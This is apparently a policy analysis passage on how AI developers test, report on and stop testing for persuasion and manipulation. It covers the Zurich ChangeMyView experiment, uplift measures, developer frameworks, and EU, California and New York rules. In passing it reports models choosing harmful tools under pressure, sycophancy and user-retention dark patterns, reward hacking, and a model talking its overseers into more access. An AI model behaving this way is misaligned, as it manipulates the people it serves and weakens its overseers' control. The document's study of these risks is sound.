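The University of Zurich's experiment on ChangeMyView had few of these protections. Over about four months ending in March 2025, the researchers posted more than a thousand AI-written comments from accounts that posed as ordinary users. They tailored some replies by having another model guess the recipient's age, gender and politics from earlier posts. Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part, and the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. The moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended and told users in April. A university ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform people as far as possible and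 to follow the forum's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. After protests, the researchers decided not to publish their results.

The Zurich team had argued that people would behave differently if they knew about the test. This is partly true, since disclosing a model's intent to persuade makes it less persuasive. But Akbulut and colleagues hid the model's goal from people who knew they were in a study, and told them the truth at the end. The Zurich team's setting was more natural, but the team had to deceive people who had never volunteered. Someone who opened up to a supposed rape victim was deceived about something much more personal than a farm subsidy.

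If a developer stops testing for ethical reasons but releases the model anyway, millions of people may face the same tactics without a consent form, a debriefing or a limit on topics. This is a good argument for running a trial if its result could change the release or its safeguards. If the developer would release the same model whatever the result, the trial misleads participants with very little benefit.

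### When a test teaches persuasion

A persuasion trial records what worked on whom, and someone can use that data to make a model more persuasive, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with their reward model.

The risk differs greatly between a trial's outputs. The finding that a model moved people by nine points can't be used to train another one. A list of effective prompts is more useful to a propagandist, although the best prompt in those trials was just an obvious instruction to supply facts. Thousands of transcripts, each paired with the participant's change of mind, are the most dangerous because they can be used directly as training data. A developer can publish the size of the effect and keep the transcripts private. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes store sensitive research plans in restricted archives, where independent reviewers can check the methods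 before data collection starts.

Secrecy doesn't protect users from the developer. A team that wants to sell more subscriptions could use the test transcripts to tune the company's chatbot, so the developer also needs to restrict access inside the company. This risk is a weak reason to avoid testing, because a company with millions of users already has far more conversations to learn from.

### Bans and monitoring

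OpenAI named three replacements for its persuasion category: its Model Spec, limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

A ban on campaigning gives the company grounds to close an account, but it doesn't reveal which accounts are breaking the rule. A consultant who asks for a friendly text about childcare costs may be working for a candidate or a nursery. The rule also doesn't cover an assistant that influences its user outside a campaign. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can ignore the rule.

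Monitoring shows what people do with a model. A developer can count how many users ask for investment advice or spend hours with an AI companion. These counts can help estimate reach, which was the most uncertain number in the earlier campaign calculation. Monitoring can also catch tactics that no tester thought of.

A developer rarely learns what its chatbot's messages led people to do. If a fraudster copies the messages into another app, the company may have the drafts but no record of who paid. Even when the whole conversation takes place in its own product, the company doesn't know what the user would have done without the chatbot. Asking users wouldn't reliably show this either, since the specialists in Herdagdelen and colleagues' experiment rarely mentioned their AI agent's influence.

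A developer could find out by removing a suspected influence in a randomised experiment in its own product. If it thought that memory was slanting political answers, for example, it could switch memory off for those questions for a random half of its users and compare what the two groups did. Nobody would face more influence than before, so this is easier to defend than secretly making the assistant more persuasive for half its users, which would repeat the Zurich team's mistake on a much larger scale. Users should still know that the company runs such experiments. The experiment would also come too late for anyone the assistant had already influenced.

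### Tests of propensity only

A developer can test a model before release without recruiting participants by counting manipulative tactics in its replies to simulated users, but this doesn't show whether the tactics work.

A low rate can also result from an easy test. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) describes PropensityBench, in which a model working as an agent chooses between a safe tool that keeps failing and a harmful one that works. On average, models chose the harmful tool in 18.6% of cases without pressure and 46.9% under pressure. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest rate without pressure, at 2.2%. Under maximum pressure, its rate rose to 10.5% when the harmful tool was labeled honestly and 40.3% when the tool had a harmless-sounding name.

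PropensityBench covers biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and models that copy themselves, so these figures don't directly measure manipulation. But a developer could use the same design to test for it, by giving a model a sales target and a simulated customer who rejects every honest argument, then checking whether the model invents a deadline to pressure the customer. If the customer accepted the first good argument, the test wouldn't show what the model does when honest arguments fail.

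### Independent trackers

Outside organisations also run safety tests and publish the scores. Gray Swan writes its own tests, runs them on new releases and keeps the questions private so that they don't end up in training data. In early December 2026, its tracker had 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. Gray Swan lists harmful manipulation as one of four catastrophic risks, alongside chemical weapons, biological weapons and loss of control.

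Gray Swan's front page lists a score of 30.7% on its Dark Patterns benchmark for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a Google model from November 2026, with no explanation of what that is a percentage of. The other scores on the page use different units. The chemical misuse score is the chance that one attempt gets past a model's safeguards, and the reward hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated.

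The term "dark patterns" is also broader than manipulation in the sense of changing someone's beliefs. In an earlier benchmark, *DarkBench* (2025), Kran and colleagues used it for six kinds of behaviour:

- favouring the developer's own products
- trying to keep users in the conversation
- sycophancy
- presenting the model as if it were human
- producing harmful content
- "sneaking"

Gray Swan may define the term differently. But if its benchmark resembles DarkBench, a model could score badly by flattering users and praising its developer's products, without ever arguing for a political view or a bad investment. The 30.7% figure would then measure how the model behaves, not the share of users whose minds it changes.

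Other trackers may not cover persuasion. Concordia AI's monitoring platform covers models from 15 developers but, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, tracks only cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia argues for independent tracking because developers' reports on their own models lack a common standard and outside verification, and because one-off tests by outsiders don't show how risks change over time. These reasons apply to persuasion too. A tracker can apply the same test to every company's models, which would prevent a developer from choosing a flattering comparison. But unless the developer cooperates, the tracker has to wait until a model is released and test it with its safeguards on.

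### Who can test early and without safeguards

A developer can always test its own model before release and without safeguards. Others need the developer's permission to do so, but once it releases the model's weights, anyone can remove the safeguards.

Whether researchers need an unrestricted model depends on what they are testing. Public models readily argue about pensions or rail lines, so academics can measure that kind of persuasion well with the ordinary product, though later than the developer could. But a public model may refuse to run a romance scam. To test fraud and other harmful manipulation, outsiders need a version that rarely refuses, and developers have good reasons not to share it widely.

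A government institute is the most obvious candidate for this access. The UK's AI Security Institute has helped run some of the largest persuasion trials and has tested some companies' models before release. It doesn't profit from a model's release, and it can put several companies' models in the same trial. Vaccaro and colleagues want such institutes to keep secure records of results, combine data from different developers and look for trends across the industry. But where access is voluntary, a developer can refuse it or provide it too late for a proper trial. An institute may also give persuasion a low priority if its government worries more about cyberattacks.

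Outside scrutiny is also patchy for other risks. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that the latest frameworks from five large developers sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and "genuinely independent audits". Before a company drops its own persuasion tests because others can do them, it should make sure that someone else has the access to run them and intends to do so.

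### A standard measure of uplift

Vaccaro and colleagues propose that developers routinely measure *harmful capability uplift*, which is how much a model increases a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. They recommend an experiment with at least three groups:

- people working without AI, but with web search and other ordinary tools
- the AI working alone
- people working with the AI

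The main result is a ratio:

uplift = performance of people with the AI ÷ performance of people without it

A ratio of 1 means the AI made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means people did five times as well with it. The group in which the AI works alone shows whether people added anything to its output or just passed it on.

Vaccaro and colleagues list nine published uplift evaluations, all on biological, chemical or cyber threats. Four give no sample size, and the largest of the rest had 100 participants. The persuasion trials had tens of thousands. So the human studies of persuasion, which OpenAI stopped tracking, are much larger than the listed evaluations of risks it still tracks. The persuasion studies measure changes of opinion better than severe harm, but the difference in size makes it hard to argue that persuasion is unusually difficult to study with people.

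Most existing persuasion trials lack the third group. Hackenburg and colleagues compared human persuaders with AI, but banned the humans from using AI to write their messages. Their results still allow a rough estimate of uplift. Ordinary workers moved people by 4.7 points and the AI by about 12.9. If workers pasted in the AI's messages and these had the same effect, the uplift would be 2.7 (12.9 divided by 4.7). The same calculation gives 1.4 for the coached debaters. Both are well below 5, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest uplift that would matter for safety.

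The uplift is much larger if performance means the total effect in a day. Suppose a worker can hold 30 conversations and a chatbot 3,000. The uplift is then about 270, because the worker with the chatbot reaches a hundred times as many people and has a larger effect on each of them. Vaccaro and colleagues value the ratio because it has no units and can be compared across tasks, but in persuasion the choice of task can determine whether a model looks harmless or alarming.

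The ratio is also hard to interpret when the baseline is small. If people can't do a task at all without AI, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given people a new ability. That makes sense when a novice becomes able to make a virus. In persuasion, a baseline near zero may only mean that the trial was too small to measure a modest human effect. The canvassers had raised money for years, yet their effect on donations in the June 2026 figures could have been as low as zero.

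The ratio would cover a model that writes propaganda for someone else to post, which Google's threshold excludes. But it applies only when somebody is using the model to cause harm, so it doesn't fit an assistant that influences its own user, because the assistant hasn't made anyone better at causing harm.

The proposal's statistical advice would improve persuasion trials whatever measure a developer chose. Vaccaro and colleagues ask for a 95% chance of detecting an effect that matters, instead of the usual 80%, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. This takes about two-thirds more participants. They also recommend equivalence tests. In these, as in the non-inferiority trials described earlier, "no significant difference" doesn't count as proof of safety.

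### A cheaper schedule

Vaccaro and colleagues don't expect a human trial for every version. They suggest using past trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then estimating a new model's uplift from its scores. Developers would keep human trials for spot checks and for models whose estimated uplift passes a set limit. A schedule for persuasion could look like this:

| When | Test | Compared with |
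|---|---|---|
| Every release, including small updates | Attempt rates, rated arguments and counts of manipulative tactics | The previous model and one fixed older model |
| When a benchmark or general capability score jumps, or the product gains a feature such as memory | A trial with people | The same two models, in the same trial |
| Once a year, whatever the scores | A larger trial on several subjects, with a follow-up after a month | The year's main models and the fixed older model |

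The developer would have to decide in advance how large a jump in scores would lead to a trial; otherwise it could explain away each jump. A trial of three models and a control group, with about 900 people in each, could rule out an increase of more than two points if the models were equally persuasive. At £4 a person, this would cost about £14,000. The developer could prepare the materials and get ethics approval beforehand, so that a trial would delay a release by weeks at most.

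The main objection is that benchmark scores may not predict how a model affects people. Dementaviciute and colleagues compared rankings that disagreed too much for all of them to predict this well. The GPT-4o update described earlier suggests that general capability isn't a safe substitute.

In their appendix, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting a safe task as a substitute for a dangerous one if uplift on the two has a correlation of at least 0.25. That standard is fairly loose. Squaring 0.25 gives about 0.06, so the safe task could leave 94% of the variation in uplift on the dangerous one unexplained. A benchmark that weak would miss many of the jumps in uplift it is meant to detect.

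The yearly trial limits the damage when benchmarks miss an increase in persuasiveness. If they miss one in March, a trial in December can still find it, because each trial compares the new model with the same older one. But by then people would have used the more persuasive model for nine months.

Developers could check how serious the objection is without recruiting participants, because Hackenburg and colleagues have already measured how persuasive 19 models are. If those models are still available, a developer could run the benchmarks on them and see whether the scores match the measured effects. Nineteen models are enough to identify a benchmark that ranks the least persuasive models first, but too few to fit a formula that combines many benchmarks. A relationship found in models from 2025 also might not hold for later ones.

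## What stopping means for safety reports and legal duties

If a developer's system card has no section on manipulation, outsiders can't tell from the card whether the company ran no test or ran one and didn't publish the result. The law doesn't always resolve this, because European rules can require a company to assess manipulation without requiring it to publish its findings.

### What five developers report

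OpenAI's promises to test models, publish results and bring in outside evaluators cover only its tracked categories, which no longer include persuasion. OpenAI may still run persuasion tests without reporting them. Its November 2026 statement on managing frontier risk doesn't clarify whether it does, since persuasion appears in none of its headings.

Google kept its manipulation threshold, although it accepts part of the case for treating persuasion as less urgent than weapons. It recommends only moderately strict protection against theft for a model that reaches the threshold, because it believes the harm would build slowly and society can defend itself. OpenAI removed its persuasion category partly for a similar reason, that society can respond.

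xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), published in April, reports that the model refuses almost all harmful requests in chat, even when testers try to get round its safeguards. A refusal rate doesn't show how well the model can manipulate people. The company gave an early version of the model to outside evaluators, whom it doesn't name, and writes that they tested "a variety of domains" with a focus on catastrophic risk. That description leaves open whether they looked at manipulation. An earlier card, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), treats the ability to manipulate people as relevant to loss of control.

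The table's entries for Anthropic and Meta come from older documents. In the October 2024 edition of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic recognised the risks of highly persuasive models but considered the capability too poorly understood to include in its commitments. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Neither document shows whether the company tests persuasion outside its framework, or what it does now.

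A dash in the table leaves the point open. It doesn't mean that the company ran no test.

| Developer | Document | Threshold | Test run | Result published | Outside tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | None | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon report (October 2026) | Yes, exploratory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 card (April 2026) | — | — | — | Yes, but perhaps not for manipulation |
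| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy (October 2024) | None | — | — | — |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | None | — | — | — |

Google publishes the most. The Argon report runs to 217 pages, but Zvi complains that it often gives scores with no way to tell what they mean. He had also objected that Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro did not name its outside testers. He argues that if Google named them, they could confirm the basic facts on the day of release, even if their own full reports took longer.

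### What a missing result conceals

A series of results lets readers follow a risk from one model to the next, as Google's cybersecurity tests show. Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an annotated copy of part of Google's card, records that the next version was more capable but still below the Critical Capability Level. With Gemini 4 Argon, Google could no longer rule out that the model was approaching that level without safeguards. Readers of all three reports could see that the risk had been growing before Google reached that conclusion.

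Suppose another company publishes three cards in a year and has set its manipulation threshold at an attitude shift 15 points larger than a static text produces.

| Card | Reported effect over static text | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, January | 8 points (95% interval 6 to 10) | Below the threshold |
| Model B, June | 10 points (8 to 12), "no significant difference" from Model A | Below the threshold, but possibly almost 5 points above Model A |
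| Model C, December | No mention of manipulation | Nothing |

The "almost 5 points" comes from combining the two margins of error, assuming that the company ran a separate trial for each model:

difference between B and A = 2 ± √(2² + 2²) = 2 ± 2.8 points

The interval runs from −0.8 to 4.8. It includes zero, so the company's statement is correct, but a substantial increase is also possible. Without the numbers, a reader couldn't know whether "no significant difference" described two nearly identical models or a trial too small to tell them apart.

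The missing result in Model C's card has at least three possible explanations. The company may have run no test, found 10 points again and considered the result too uninteresting to publish, or found 16 points and chosen not to disclose it. Because companies like to publish good news, a reader could take the omission as a sign of a bad result, but only if the reader knows that the company ran the test. If it is just as likely that nobody had time to run it, the reader can infer very little from the omission.

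The gap also affects later cards. If the company writes next year that Model D shows "no significant difference from Model C", readers won't know the number Model D is being compared with. This matters in particular for Google's threshold, which refers to "additional" harm. Google explains in a footnote that this means additional to a world without generative AI, so a comparison with the previous Gemini isn't enough.

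Developers sometimes release a model without any model card. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report, and that critics said this broke promises the company had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google later used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the baseline for evaluating Gemini 3 Pro's ability to manipulate people.

Other developers lose information too. Google's framework lets it consider what rivals' public models can do, and how strong their safeguards are, when deciding whether a risky model is acceptable. It can't make that comparison properly for manipulation if its rivals publish nothing. Outside researchers can fill part of the gap, as Kowal and colleagues did when they ran the same test on OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models. But their test counts attempts to persuade, so it can't replace measurements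 of how much a model influences people.

Readers can also miss the removal of a risk category. In August 2026, sixteen months after OpenAI removed persuasion, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) still listed "harmful persuasion" among the risks in OpenAI's framework. Someone who relied on that article would have concluded from the lack of persuasion results in OpenAI's reports that the company had tested the model and found nothing alarming.

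### What the European Code requires

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies that offer general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning the most capable models, which can cause large-scale harm across the Union. These duties include evaluating the models and assessing and reducing their systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out the details. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

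The Code's safety and security chapter names four systemic risks that all its signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at decision-makers with a lot at stake. It specifically mentions long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

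This definition covers cases that Google's and OpenAI's frameworks leave out. It could include a model that writes propaganda for others to post, whereas Google's threshold concerns only conversations with the model itself. It could also include a manipulated election that causes no deaths, which wouldn't meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that covers manipulation. Meta refused to sign. If Meta offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, it still has duties under the Act and must show the European Commission by other means that it meets them.

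For harmful manipulation, a signatory has to:

- define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached
- evaluate the model with methods that are at least state of the art, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be
- have qualified independent evaluators test the model too, unless it is similar to or safer than a model already shown to be safe, or the company has looked for evaluators and found none
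- keep monitoring the risk after release
- send the EU's AI Office a report on the model that explains the results and why the remaining risk is acceptable

The Code doesn't require a randomised trial. Its examples of evaluations include benchmarks, adversarial testing, simulations and uplift studies with people, so a company could try to comply using an inexpensive method. It is doubtful whether one game with a simulated target counts as state of the art, given how poorly Dementaviciute and colleagues' rankings agreed.

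The public may see little of this. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information. The AI Office could therefore hold a full manipulation assessment for a model whose public card doesn't mention manipulation.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

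### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing *catastrophic risk* and to follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

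A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model has to do this in one of three ways. It could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user.

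The law doesn't mention persuasion, but theft here includes theft by false pretences, which is fraud, so an AI agent that ran a huge investment scam by itself could qualify. The threshold is also much lower than OpenAI's. At $20,000 a victim, a scam would need 50,000 victims to take $1 billion, compared with 10 million in the earlier calculation for OpenAI's definition. If one in a thousand people contacted paid, as in that calculation, the agent would have to contact 50 million people, which is a lot for one incident but possible for an automated system.

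The table gives a reading of how the two sets of rules apply to four cases.

| Case | EU Code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A popular assistant covertly shifts how millions of people vote | Covered as harmful manipulation | Not covered |
| An unsupervised agent defrauds people of more than $1 billion in one incident | Probably covered as harmful manipulation | Covered |
| A gang uses a chatbot to write scam messages | Covered only on a very large scale | Probably not covered, because people direct the scam |
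| A model talks its overseers into giving it more access | Covered as loss of control | Covered only if it could lead to deaths or losses on the scale above |

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it follows the Californian law closely, including in how it defines catastrophic risk, so it covers persuasion in much the same narrow circumstances. But the deadline for reporting a safety incident is 72 hours in New York and normally 15 days in California.

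SB 53 also requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but this does little when a system card leaves a subject out, because the company may not have made any statement about it.

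### Dropping the threshold but still owing the assessment

In Europe, a developer that removes manipulation from its best-known safety framework may still have to assess it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no persuasion threshold, but the company signed the Code, so it needs a measurable risk tier for harmful manipulation in another document. The obvious place is its Frontier Governance Framework, which already lists the risk.

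OpenAI's argument there, that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it, doesn't remove this duty, because the Code lists monitoring in addition to evaluation. OpenAI could reasonably use the argument to justify a smaller evaluation, since the Code allows companies to match their effort to the risk, but it would be harder to justify having no evaluation at all.

In California, a developer's legal duties after it stops persuasion testing depend on which tests it drops. Tests that measure only how far a model shifts opinions on issues such as pensions have little to do with catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, so a developer that drops them probably doesn't have to do any further assessment. But if the tests measured whether an agent could defraud people or deceive its overseers, the law may still require the developer to assess those risks.

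OpenAI removed its persuasion category before SB 53's duty to justify changes took effect, so it owed California no justification. A company that did the same today might argue that the category went beyond what the law requires, so removing it wasn't a material change. A regulator could answer that the category included autonomous fraud. A company that keeps a separate framework for legal compliance might also argue that the document it changed isn't the one the law covers. Whether or not the law requires a written justification, publishing one would benefit the public and take the company very little effort.

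### Google moves its assessors

A company that keeps its threshold must still decide who runs the tests and who approves what it publishes. In August 2026, Google was moving the 90 people in its AI Responsibility team from Google DeepMind to Global Affairs, the division that handles lobbying, government relations and public policy. *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT that cites Quartz, reported that Google expected to finish the move in early September. The team assesses whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its work is also relevant to manipulation because the team studies how people use chatbots and how chatbots affect them psychologically.

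Several members of the team worried that the move could limit their independence and their access to the people who build the models. Helen King, the vice-president who leads the team and wrote Google DeepMind's March post on manipulation, replied that the team's work wouldn't change. She said it would keep its headcount, computing resources and access to DeepMind, and that Google would continue to support external publication. Google said it made the move to bring its safety and responsibility teams together and give them more influence over models and products.

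The staff have good reason to be concerned. A lobbying division wants lawmakers to believe that the company's products are safe and that new rules are unnecessary, and a bad manipulation result would make both claims harder to defend. Its managers could delay a study or ask for a shorter summary without falsifying anything, and outsiders would see only a card with less information.

But the team also had conflicts of interest at DeepMind, which has its own reasons to want a model released on time. Assessors who no longer report to the people building the model may find it easier to give them bad news. The team's independence depends more on whether it can publish results its managers dislike than on which division it sits in, and King's assurances don't cover publishing such results.

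The Argon report, the first major report after the move, gives no sign that Google has become more secretive. Google published it in October and, in a passage quoted by Zvi, wrote that it had "expanded some of our previous assessments substantially". Much of that work probably began before the team moved, so later reports will be a better test.

### What a notice of discontinuation should contain

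A developer that stops testing for persuasion can avoid much of this confusion by publishing a notice. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, an article on how companies turn test results into safety claims, suggests what readers need. Its main case is OpenAI's GPT-4o system card, which combined mixed findings for different media under a single Medium rating for persuasion. The article argues that readers should be able to see what the company tested, what it compared the model with, which rule it used to set the rating, whether safeguards were on, how hard testers tried to get round them, and what remained uncertain.

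Those details matter even more for a final result, because nobody will get another chance to clarify it. An adequate notice would contain:

- **What is ending:** the threshold, the test or the publication of results, and the first model affected.
- **The last result:** the model version, the baseline, the number of participants, the margin of error, and the details listed in the article.
- **The reason:** which criterion the risk fails, stated precisely enough for someone to show later that it no longer applies.
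- **The replacement:** what the company will do instead, and which harms this won't detect.
- **Remaining legal duties:** which assessments the company still makes for regulators, and where the public can read a summary.
- **The means to resume:** whether the company will keep the old models and test materials, and whether outsiders can use them.
- **The way back:** what evidence would restart the tests, who would decide, and the date of the next review.

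Every later system card should then include a sentence such as "We did not test this model for manipulation; we last did so in June 2026, with Model B." This would keep readers from mistaking a missing test for a low result.

A company may worry that such a notice would help people misuse its models or give lawyers material to use against it. The risk of misuse is small, because a notice doesn't need to include prompts or transcripts. Where a detail is sensitive, SB 53 offers a useful precedent. It lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they have to describe what kind of information they removed and why. The legal worry is more realistic, since a written reason is easier to challenge than silence, but being open to challenge also makes it useful to everyone else.

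Companies already keep this kind of record for smaller changes. *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) lists six changes that Google recorded in the latest version of its framework, including one as minor as adding a glossary. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Zvi) quotes a change log in which OpenAI notes that it lowered the priority of one rule about side effects. Zvi still had to have a separate comparison of the two versions made, because OpenAI had also moved or reworded a lot of other text.

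OpenAI's 2025 explanation for removing the persuasion category meets part of this standard. The company announced the change, gave a reason, and named the policies that would cover persuasion instead. But it didn't say which criterion persuasion failed, which tests it would still run before a release, or what evidence would lead it to restore the category. It also didn't give a final result to compare later models with.

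OpenAI could supply these details in the new version of its framework. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, much of the current document dates from 2023. The persuasion levels date from the same year, and OpenAI's latest published persuasion ratings are for models it has since replaced.
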